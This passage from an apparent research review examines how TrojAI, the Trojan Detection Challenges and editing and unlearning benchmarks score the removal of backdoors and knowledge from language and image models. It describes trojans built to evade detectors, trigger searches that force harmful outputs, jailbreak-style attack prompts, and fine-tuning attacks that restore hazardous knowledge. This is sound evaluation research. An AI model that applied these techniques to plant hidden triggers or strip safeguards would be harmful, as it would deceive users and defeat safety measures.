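TrojAI began as a detection programme, in which teams estimated how likely a model was to contain a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover removal, which it calls mitigation. The June 2024 mitigation round used 24 test models that classify images, and the October 2024 round used 21 language models.

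The evaluation works as follows:

1. NIST trains clean and poisoned models, and keeps back normal and triggered inputs for testing.
2. A team's program receives a model, with no indication of whether it contains a trojan. NIST may also supply a few example inputs.
3. The program returns a repaired model, sometimes with a filter for suspicious inputs.
4. NIST runs the result on both sets of test inputs and calculates a score called fidelity.

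Fidelity is the proportion of the attack success rate (ASR) that the program has eliminated, multiplied by the proportion of accuracy that the model has kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For language models, the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test that SemEval also used, replaces accuracy. A clean model has no trojan to remove, so NIST sets the first factor to 1.

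Team A and Team B in the invented example would both have a fidelity of 0.97 because the formula does not include poisoned accuracy. The TrojAI leaderboard showed poisoned accuracy separately, but a team could come first even if its model gave wrong answers on triggered inputs.

### A high score with the trojan still in the weights

The best image result that Reese and colleagues describe came from PSMA, a program developed at the research institute SRI International. PSMA is a second neural network that compares the suspect model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on up to 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious-looking inputs, and the other corrects the activity so that the model gives the right answer. The table compares both versions with weight pruning, which repairs a model by deleting some of its weights.

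| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The original table labels the attack success column as poisoned accuracy, but the discussion around it treats low values as good. The text also gives the last fidelity score as 0.94.)

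Neither version of PSMA changes the suspect model's weights, so anyone who copied the model without PSMA would get the trojan intact. PSMA's score of 0.97 is good evidence that it protects the model while it is running, but no evidence that it removes the trojan. Weight pruning is the only method in the table that edits the model, and it left clean models with an accuracy of just 51 per cent. TrojAI also had a track that allowed only changes to the weights.

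PSMA had the further advantage of having learned from known trojans before it was applied to the test models. Its developers trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers from an earlier TrojAI round, half of which contained trojans, using up to 20 triggered examples per model. In a separate experiment on that round's data, the attack success rate rose from 18 to 29 per cent when the reference images came from a different kind of data.

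Other TrojAI teams developed ways to change the weights. Selective Amnesia, or SEAM, trains the model on randomly labelled images until it forgets both its normal task and the trojan, then teaches it the task again with a small number of correct labels. Most of the leading NeurIPS programs similarly damaged the model and then repaired it. ETF-FT replaces the network's final layer with a fixed, symmetrical one and retrains the rest. Reese and colleagues conclude that SEAM and ETF-FT are promising and seemed to do well on fidelity, but they give no figures.

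### Language models and the score for doing nothing

Results were much worse on language models. The table shows six of the seven leaderboard entries and a calculated score for a program that returns every model unchanged.

| Entry | Attack success rate after mitigation | MMLU | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading entry | 66% | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 59% | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| trojai-example | 76% | 0.591 | 0.455 |
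| Perspecta-IUB | 76% | 0.554 | 0.418 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 41% | 0.251 | 0.298 |
| PL-GIFT | 58% | 0.234 | 0.224 |
| Every model unchanged (calculated) | About 80% | About 0.59 | About 0.43 |

The leaderboard lists average MMLU scores for the poisoned models, the clean models and all models together. These averages are consistent only if 12 of the 21 test models were poisoned and nine were clean. A program that did nothing would score 0 for each poisoned model and 1 for each clean one, so it would average 9/21, or about 0.43.

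This calculation assumes that the published fidelity is an average over all 21 models, and the leader's figures support that. The leader's attack success rate was still 66 per cent, so its fidelity on the poisoned models alone could not have been much above 0.34. The clean models must have raised the average to 0.52.

A program that did nothing would therefore have finished ahead of three of the seven entries. A program that reduced every model to guessing, and eliminated the trojans in the process, would have scored about 0.42, since guessing on MMLU gives 0.25 and the original models scored about 0.59. The leading program scored less than 0.1 higher than either of these would have. Calculated from the published scores, the average attack success rate before mitigation was roughly 80 per cent, so the leading program reduced it by only about 14 percentage points.

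The order of the top two entries is also very uncertain. With 21 test models, a change of about 0.26 in the score for a single model could have reversed it. The third-place entry, trojai-example, has the same name as the sample code that NIST gives to teams.

### Overfitting and specialisation in TrojAI

NIST limited how often each TrojAI team could submit, but teams could still overfit to the hidden test models through their scores. In detection rounds, NIST usually kept a third set of models, the holdout set, besides the public training models and the hidden test models.

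In a round from February 2021, the evaluators checked for overfitting by comparing each detector's results on 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. If a detector did much better on the training models than on the others, it had probably memorised features of the public data. If it did much better on the test models than on the holdout models, the team had probably adapted it to the leaderboard.

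Reese and colleagues found signs of overfitting to the training models but not to the test set. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden test and holdout sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and passed the threshold for beating the round. In the examples they examined, scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set. This agrees with the evidence from Kaggle that a hidden test set and limits on submissions usually keep adaptive overfitting small.

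Neither mitigation round had a holdout set, so nobody can run the same check on the removal programs. Those rounds also used only 21 or 24 test models, so teams could benefit from chance more easily than in the detection round with 288.

The evaluators also tested whether detectors were too specialised by running the detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. All three rounds involved image classifiers, but several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. The ARM-UCSD team's entries for the December 2020 round, for example, did badly on the models from both August 2020 and February 2021. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved over time, and some of its last detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

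Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors still worked when the type of network or source of data changed, but were extremely sensitive to details such as learning rates and the trigger's properties. NIST's *Results* page warns that each leaderboard score applies only to its own data set and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Checking a repair without the trigger

Someone who buys a suspect model cannot measure its attack success rate or poisoned accuracy, because both require the trigger. The buyer can run a detector on the repaired model instead, but detectors may miss a remaining trojan.

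The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge shows how much the result depends on the detector. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) measured detection by AUC, as SemEval did for its membership attack. The best entrant scored 99.98 per cent, while the best published method scored 73.7 per cent and guessing would score 50 per cent.

In another track, entrants had to plant trojans that the organisers' detectors would miss. The best of those detectors had an AUC of 94.1 per cent on ordinary trojans, but only 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, on trojans made with a method from the NJUST team. The organisers then trained 1,000 small digit-recognition networks, half of them with NJUST's trojans, and challenged entrants to identify which networks had them. Two teams reached 100 per cent, while the three published detectors scored between 49.0 and 60.3 per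 cent.

So one group of detectors could barely detect trojans that another group detected easily. A buyer who finds nothing with last year's detector learns little about what a newer one would find.

Finding the trigger was harder still. Entrants had to mark where it appeared in the image, and the organisers scored them by dividing the overlap between the marked and true areas by the total area the two covered. The winner averaged 28.4 per cent, which Mazeika and colleagues consider a great improvement on the best baseline's 6.6 per cent. But some removal methods first reconstruct the trigger and then delete the parts of the network that respond to it, so a poor reconstruction may leave part of the trojan in place.

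Partial removal could make a trojan harder to detect. For a language-model round in April 2024, NIST included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a later test on 12 models that NIST had excluded under this rule. Four detectors with perfect scores in the original round did worse on these models, and the lowest score was roughly at the level of guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker trojans lowered the median detector's score only slightly, by less than 0.05.

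An incomplete repair also leaves a trigger that works less often, although none of these weak trojans came from a repair. Such a trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If it works 7 per cent of the time, as the triggers did under the better version of PSMA, an attacker with 50 independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Triggers that nobody planted

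Organisers can accurately measure a trojan they planted, but they do not know what other inputs make the model misbehave. A model can learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data. If most photographs of cows in its training data show grass, it may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans when somebody could exploit them like a planted trigger. In spacecraft forecasting, Kotowski and colleagues note that what looks like poisoning may come from gradual changes in the data or an unusual manoeuvre.

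To find possible natural trojans, the TrojAI evaluators took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. The list included 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 3 per cent or less in the other three. A model could be on the list because it had a real weakness or because the detectors shared a fault.

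The evaluators then attacked traffic-sign classifiers directly, using an optimisation program to design small patches that made a model misread a sign. In poisoned models, some of the most effective patches in effect reproduced the planted trigger. When those patches were excluded, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable. No patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

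Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses did not distort TrojAI's detection scores. Their conclusion is reasonable for this type of image model, but a patch that works half the time is still a problem for a driverless car, and a mitigation score would not reveal it. For poisoned models, NIST tests only the planted triggers. For clean models, it sets the trojan factor to 1, so a program could make a natural weakness worse without losing points, as long as accuracy on normal images stayed the same.

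Language models have far more possible inputs, and entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge easily found triggers that nobody had planted. The organisers had trained a model to produce 100 harmful outputs, such as a dangerous computer command, each in response to any of ten phrases. Entrants knew all 100 outputs and the phrases for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 phrases.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe how they won the category for the smaller model. Their search program adjusted an input step by step until the model produced the required output. On their own computers it succeeded for every output, and their official success rates were 97 and 98 per cent for the two model sizes. But the inputs it found barely resembled the planted phrases. No team scored above 17 per cent on the similarity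 measure, and random text scored about 14 to 16 per cent.

If a removal program had made the model ignore all 1,000 planted phrases, the attack success rate would be zero, but an attacker could still look for other inputs that produce the same command.

Some of these inputs may not be a side effect of the planting, since a powerful search may be able to force a chosen output from a clean model too. Straznickas and colleagues do report one sign of a connection: the search was often much faster, and sometimes needed only one to three steps, when they started it from a phrase planted for an unrelated output. They suspect that the training had linked the trojans inside the model, but did not establish how.

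### How both verdicts can be right

In 2023, the IEEE announced a poisoned accuracy of 98.14 per cent. In 2026, Reese and colleagues listed "Complete Trojan Removal is Still Unsolved" among their main findings. The two statements are compatible because they concern different things.

The IEEE figure describes how repaired image classifiers responded to triggers that the organisers had planted and could test. TrojAI's best image result on that narrower task was similar, although it came from a filter. The 2026 verdict covers more types of model, including language models, where the leading program left most of the trojans' effect in place. It also concerns a defender who does not know the trigger and wants to be certain that nothing remains.

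Testing one trigger on more faces cannot show whether a different trigger works. If organisers try the yellow sticker on 3,000 faces and it never works, they can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate on similar faces is below about 0.1 per cent. Testing another 3,000 faces with the same result would halve that limit, but the organisers would still not know whether a blue sticker works.

Even for the planted trigger, a low success rate shows only how the model behaves now. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out that features of the backdoor may remain in a model that passes this test. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of the defences it tested failed when an attacker tried to reactivate the backdoor.

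Reese and colleagues therefore call for removal methods with provable guarantees. Researchers have proposed some certified defences, including one that adds noise during training to make a model more robust, but a buyer who receives a finished model cannot control how it was trained.

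## Rewriting stored facts and behaviours: what editing scores measure

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a language model, such as the name of somebody's husband. The editor supplies the new answer, whereas in unlearning it is hard to define what the model should output once the old answer is gone. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. The two fields overlap, since EasyEdit, a software toolkit for editing, also treats erasing a phone number as a kind of edit.

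Public contests on knowledge editing are very rare. CCKS, a Chinese conference on knowledge graphs, would be a natural host but seems never to have published results for one. CCL (2025), a Chinese conference on computational linguistics, ran 12 shared tasks, none on editing. The nearest example is a 2024 contest on making a model less toxic, which permitted editing as one of several methods. The evidence on editing scores therefore comes almost entirely from research benchmarks. Benchmarks cannot show who would win a contest, but they show which scoring choices would make its results misleading.

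### One edit and three measures

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that cannot name the husband of the photographer Grete Stern. The edit is meant to make it answer "Horacio Coppola".

| Measure | Question after the edit | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (also called reliability) | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
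| Generalisation | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 |

Researchers repeat this for thousands of edits and report the average for each measure.

The locality question here is easy to pass because a London clock tower has nothing to do with Grete Stern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test, with questions about other subjects that have the same original answer. For example, if an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. (Researchers often use false facts because the model cannot already know them.) An edit that made "Rome" more likely for every famous building would fail this test but might pass the clock tower question. The paper also checks whether the old answer still appears next to the new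 one, which a test of efficacy alone can miss.

### Teacher forcing

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In normal use, it chooses each token on the basis of the question and the tokens it has already written. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces the model's own earlier tokens with the correct ones. If *x* is the question, *c* stands for the correct tokens and *a* for the model's choices, the difference is:

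teacher forcing: *a*ⱼ is the token *v* with the highest *p*(*v* | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ⱼ₋₁)

free generation: *a*ⱼ is the token *v* with the highest *p*(*v* | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ⱼ₋₁)

Suppose a model should answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", but an edit has failed and it would answer "Max Planck". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong. The evaluator then gives it "Wilhelm", and it predicts "Conrad". Given "Wilhelm Conrad", it predicts "Röntgen". The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so if each word counts as one token, this failed edit scores 0.67.

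Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. The evaluator stops at the last token of the correct answer, so it never scores anything the model would have added.

Many editing methods also use teacher forcing in training. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) studies edits that insert a whole passage of new facts. Even before the edit, the model can predict later parts of a passage more easily because the earlier parts hint at what follows. The training loss therefore understates how much the model still has to learn, and edited models have trouble recalling the later facts when the passage is not in the prompt.

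### *The Mirage of Model Editing*

Yang and colleagues tested whether editing methods with near-perfect scores in published papers would score as well in ordinary question answering. They compiled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. From QAEdit they used only questions that the unedited model had got wrong, and they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

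They scored every edit in two ways. The usual test gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing and counts matching tokens. The realistic test puts an instruction before the question, lets the model generate text freely until it reaches a full stop or similar marker, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right. The table shows efficacy for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit.

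| Method | How it edits | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Retrains one part of the network on the new answer | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 0.998 | 0.216 |
| GRACE | Adds a separate memory | 0.983 | 0.012 |
| ROME | Finds the weights that store the fact and changes them | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEND | Trains a second network to work out the weight changes | 0.942 | 0.333 |
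| MEMIT | Works like ROME, for many facts at once | 0.929 | 0.552 |
| Average | | 0.968 | 0.385 |

The realistic test changes the methods' ranking as well as their scores. A contest that used the usual test would have ranked WISE second and MEMIT last. Under the realistic test, MEMIT comes third, WISE fifth, and GRACE, which gets almost no answers right, comes last.

The new questions are not the main reason for the fall, because average efficacy across the three models also dropped on two older benchmarks, from 0.956 to 0.438 on ZsRE and from 0.965 to 0.557 on CounterFact. Researchers had reported much of their success on these two benchmarks.

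To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the parts of the test separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual test) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 | 0.971 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 | 0.805 |
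| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 | 0.613 |
| Judge the answer as right or wrong, with no partial credit | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 | 0.545 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.344 |

Teacher forcing accounts for 19 points of the fall here, but its effect depends on the rest of the test. When no instruction preceded the question, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered the average by only 4 points. Letting the model end its own answer then lowered it by another 61 points.

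Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. One wrote Röntgen's full name over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began correctly with "April 1st" but added "ends at noon on April 2nd". A user could still learn from the first answer who won the prize, but the second is wrong as a whole. The last row of the table therefore measures partly whether a model gives the right answer and partly whether it stops there. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also concludes that teacher forcing inflates results, but notes that most target answers have fewer than five tokens, while evaluators often let models write up to 512.

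Searching a long output for the right answer has the opposite fault, since a model that keeps writing has more chances to mention it. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) had models write 64 tokens per question and reported a manual check of 150 examples in which a match first appeared in the second half of the output. A contest could avoid both problems by setting the same short length limit for every question and judging everything within it.

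Researchers have only partly adopted the stricter test. EasyEdit added it in March 2025 but kept teacher forcing as an option. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate freely but still cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit. In the sequence above, those two choices account for the difference between average scores of 0.613 and 0.344.

Some newer methods do much better on the same questions. *Knowledge Editing on QAEdit*, wizwand's page of published results, lists an efficacy of 75.1 per cent for EtCon, a method from December 2025, on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. FT-M scores 14.6 per cent on that model. EtCon also kept most of the model's locality, which was 36.2 per cent before editing and 32.3 per cent after.

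### Many edits in a row

A company that keeps a model up to date will make many edits to the same copy. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested all of them. Average efficacy in the realistic test was 9.3 per cent. (Their text gives this as the figure for every method except FT-M, but their table shows that it includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3 per cent.)

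FT-M's efficacy, the share of edited questions answered correctly, was 40.5 per cent, although the usual test would have put it at 95 per cent. Its average locality was only 9 per cent, meaning that it had changed most answers to unrelated questions. GRACE had perfect locality but an efficacy of about 2 per cent. If a contest averaged efficacy and locality, GRACE would score 0.51, FT-M 0.25, and a program that made no edits 0.50.

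Later edits also damage earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch did well at the start, but its efficacy fell sharply as the others were added, and each new batch was less effective than the one before. Li and Chu (2025) describe both declines in *AdaEdit*. A contest that tested each fact only straight after inserting it would miss the damage to earlier edits.

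Batch size can also decide the ranking. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 facts at once and FT-M did best when it received them one at a time, so an organiser who chose either arrangement would favour one of the two methods.

Developers have since published methods for much longer sequences of edits. EasyEdit's documentation describes UltraEdit, from June 2025, as stable up to millions of edits. How much that claim means depends on how the edits were scored. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but degrade substantially under free generation after heavy changes to the weights. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested multiple edits under free generation and found that weight-changing methods did worse than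 simply supplying the new facts as text alongside the question.

### What follows from an edited fact

Once a model has learned whom Grete Stern married, it should also be able to name Horacio Coppola's wife and the country where Stern's husband was born. EasyEdit calls this portability and measures it separately from the other three.

Edited models often fail such questions. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that methods such as MEMIT and WISE can update an isolated fact without getting the model to use it in later steps of reasoning. They attribute this to the edits changing only one or a few layers, while the model reasons through a longer chain of them. In *KELE*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) suggest a compatible explanation, that traces of the old fact remain and cause the model to revert to its original answer.

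Harder benchmarks have appeared because models can pass the simple ones. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that have several correct answers or combine several conditions. *SCEDIT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about how to do something that depends on the edited fact, and every method tested lost performance.

Organisers would have to choose follow-up questions whose answers change with the edited fact, because only those can show that the model is using it. If a model had previously named another Argentine as Stern's husband, it would answer "Argentina" both before and after the edit when asked where her husband was born.

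### Edits for safety

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that editing facts made models significantly less safe, even those that developers had trained to be safe. None of the three standard measures would reveal this unless the locality questions included harmful requests.

Researchers also edit models to make them safer. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit, which covers nine categories of unsafe content and includes prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also developed DINM, an editing method that needs only one example.

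The 2024 contest on toxic output at NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing, was based on SafeEdit. zjunlp, a research group at Zhejiang University, published the rules in *[NLPCC 2024] Shared Task 10* (2024). Entrants had to make Llama-2-7b-chat respond safely to harmful questions not used in training, both alone and combined with new attack prompts. The benchmark counts the behaviour as gone when the response is safe. It allows responses of up to 600 tokens, which avoids the truncation problem by leaving room for a model to comply after an initial refusal.

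Entrants ran the test prompts themselves and uploaded the responses, along with their own results on five tests of general ability. They were not allowed to train on the test prompts, and the organisers planned to check the best entry by running its code. The organisers last updated their page on 12 June 2024, eight days before submissions closed. It gives scores for the original model and three baselines, but no competition results. The last row below gives a calculated score for the unedited model behind an input filter that blocks every harmful request and no harmless ones, assuming that the filter's refusals earn nothing for fluency.

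| Method | Safe responses to harmful questions | Safe responses with attack prompts | Fluency | Average of all eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4% | 47.4% | 6.16 | 40.98 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.9% | 70.7% | 3.27 | 45.96 |
| DPO (training on preferred answers) | 91.1% | 77.3% | 3.59 | 46.31 |
| DINM (editing) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 5.87 | 47.23 |
| Perfect filter, model unedited (calculated) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 48.73 |

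DINM greatly improved the model's resistance to attacks, but about one attack in seven still produced an unsafe response. Fluency is on a much smaller scale than the other scores, so it has little effect on the average. Fine-tuning nearly halved fluency, but this lowered the average by less than 0.4 points.

The rules banned filters on the model's output but allowed them on its input, as long as the filter was an open model no larger or more capable than Llama-2-7b-chat. If the organisers ranked entries by this average, a perfect input filter would have beaten all three baselines without changing the model's weights.

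## Removal or concealment: what later tests find in models that passed

Some edits to a model's weights achieve little more than an input filter does. The model stops giving the old answer in the organisers' tests, but gives it again when the question is reworded or after a little further training. A winning score is good evidence of removal only if the model also passes tests that use rewording and further training.

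### What removal and concealment predict

Removal and concealment look the same in a contest because the model fails to give the old answer in both cases, but they should lead to different results in later tests. Concealed knowledge should return after brief training on unrelated text or on part of the forgotten material, or an investigator should be able to read it from the model's internal activity. Removed knowledge has to be taught again, with as much training as a model that never had it would need.

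Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition for a single fact. Let *Y* be the answer to a question nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *θ* be the trained weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after the edit. The edit has removed the fact completely if

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

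where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949, the edited weights would not differ in any predictable way.

This standard is stricter than similarity to a retrained model. A model retrained without one document may still contain a fact it learned from other documents, and would then fail Deeb and Roger's definition.

### Fast relearning without concealment

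Suppose a language model has learned 400 biographies of invented people, all written to the same pattern, and has to forget 200 of them. It should keep the pattern, because the other 200 biographies use it. If a tester then trains it on the forgotten biographies, it will learn them quickly, since only the names, dates and numbers are new. A model retrained without those 200 biographies would also know the pattern and learn them quickly, so this speed doesn't prove concealment.

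The remedy is to have the edited model and a retrained model relearn from the same examples for the same number of steps. The table gives invented results for three edits.

| Model | Correct answers before relearning | Correct answers after 20 steps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 2% | 60% | The standard |
| Edit A | 2% | 61% | No sign of concealment |
| Edit B | 2% | 95% | Concealment |
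| Edit C | 2% | 15% | The edit obstructs relearning |

Without the first row, Edit A would look like a failure. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses this control. It records how far each model's unlearning score *m* falls after *t* steps of relearning:

Δ(*M*, *t*) = *m*(*M*) − *m*(*M* after *t* steps)

If the score is the share of wrong answers, the fall is 0.58 for the retrained model, 0.59 for Edit A, 0.93 for Edit B and 0.13 for Edit C.

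Edit C shows that slow relearning does not prove removal either. *DETER* (2026) describes language models of up to 1 billion weights whose developers suppressed medical knowledge during the original training. By the paper's measure, these models were more than twice as resistant to being taught medicine later as models that had not been given medical text. If a model is harder to teach than one that never saw the data, its training has added an obstacle to learning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) therefore counts both over-recovery and under-recovery when it puts 150 edited models through relearning.

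The control needs a retrained model, which is usually too expensive for a large language model. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for one by dividing a set of facts that are unrelated to each other into two groups. They train the edited model on the first group, as an attacker would, and test it on the second. Learning when 600 events took place should not help a model date another event. If the training restores the model's accuracy on the second group, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

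They checked this assumption with randomly generated birthdays. After training on the first group of birthdays, a model that had not previously learned any of them answered at most 31.2 per cent of questions about the second group correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

### What tests found in 2024

Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. They tested three editing methods:

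- Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, by minimising −*L*(forget) + *α* · *L*(retain).
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject.
- The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

The researchers considered edits that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent, then retrained each edited model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from the model's original training, the edited models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the unedited model had after the same retraining.

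Guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the unedited model scores 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means that the edited model scores about 70 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, which is a recovery rate of 31 per cent.

By contrast, when the researchers taught the model the random birthdays through further training and then removed them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35 per cent, not far above the floor. With RMU, it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that further training changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse, though they tried only one such data set.

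This matters for SemEval, whose organisers also taught the models their documents in a further round of training. A program that removed those documents might only conceal what a model learned in its original training.

Deeb and Roger also tried their test on a model they knew still contained the facts. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and the test quickly brought it back to 83 per cent. A failed recovery would be weaker evidence, because each fact might be hidden in a different place, and exposing some facts would then not expose the rest.

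Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) recovered knowledge without changing the weights. In *Position*, they looked at 72 papers on unlearning in language models and found that 82 per cent judged success by separate sets of questions about forgotten and retained material. They then made small changes to popular benchmarks, using only questions a harmless user might ask. Some changes exposed information that the model had supposedly unlearned, and others revealed much more damage to retained knowledge than the original benchmark had shown. Questions that depended on both forgotten and retained material caused the worst failures.

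*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simply rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the forgotten subject more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored the accuracy almost completely. *TULIP* (2026) reports that rewording still sharply lowers the forgetting scores of NPO and SimNPO, two common methods, though not those of the paper's own method.

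For image models, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, tested whether an attacker could still tell which images a model had unlearned. The usual membership inference attack applies one rule to every image. Hayes and colleagues made a separate rule for each image, based on how other models behaved when they had unlearned that image and when they had never seen it. (The NeurIPS organisers' threshold attacks also treated each photograph separately.)

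Researchers trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each network unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, producing 10,240 edited models per method. Against the two best methods, the usual attack was correct less than 55 per cent of the time. The tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so a 5-point advantage would become 10 to 15 points. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks, which suggests that an attack that takes little compute can sometimes rank methods correctly even though its results overstate their protection.

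Language models did worse. Hayes and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 on 300 short texts of three kinds, then had it unlearn one kind at a time. For invented private details and false statements, the tailored attack stayed more than 80 per cent accurate. Random strings were best hidden after two passes of unlearning, but after ten they were as easy to identify as before, because the model now gave them suspiciously low probability.

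### Tampering with the weights

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods under 11 attacks. Five attacks used only prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing on this test would score 0.25.

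They also gave each edited model an unlearning score, much as a contest might. To calculate it, they subtracted the loss of general ability from the fall in WMDP accuracy, then divided the result by the largest possible fall. A perfect edit scores 1 and the original model scores 0. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP accuracy | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
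|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RR | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

A contest using this score would have ranked RR first and ELM second. After tampering, ELM's accuracy was as high as the original model's, and RR's was only slightly lower. RMU came fourth on the score but had the lowest accuracy after tampering among the methods that left the model usable. Only TAR strongly resisted tampering, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent.

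The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

Some newer methods withstand more. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that neither compressing the edited model nor training it on harmless documents raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points. But fine-tuning on the main set of relearning documents was at least as strong as any other attack against every method tested, including its own. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025), a study of 12 methods, also found that vulnerability to relearning on the forgotten subject differs substantially from vulnerability to training on other subjects. A claim that a model passed a relearning test therefore means little unless the tester specifies the training text.

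### Whether the test teaches the answer

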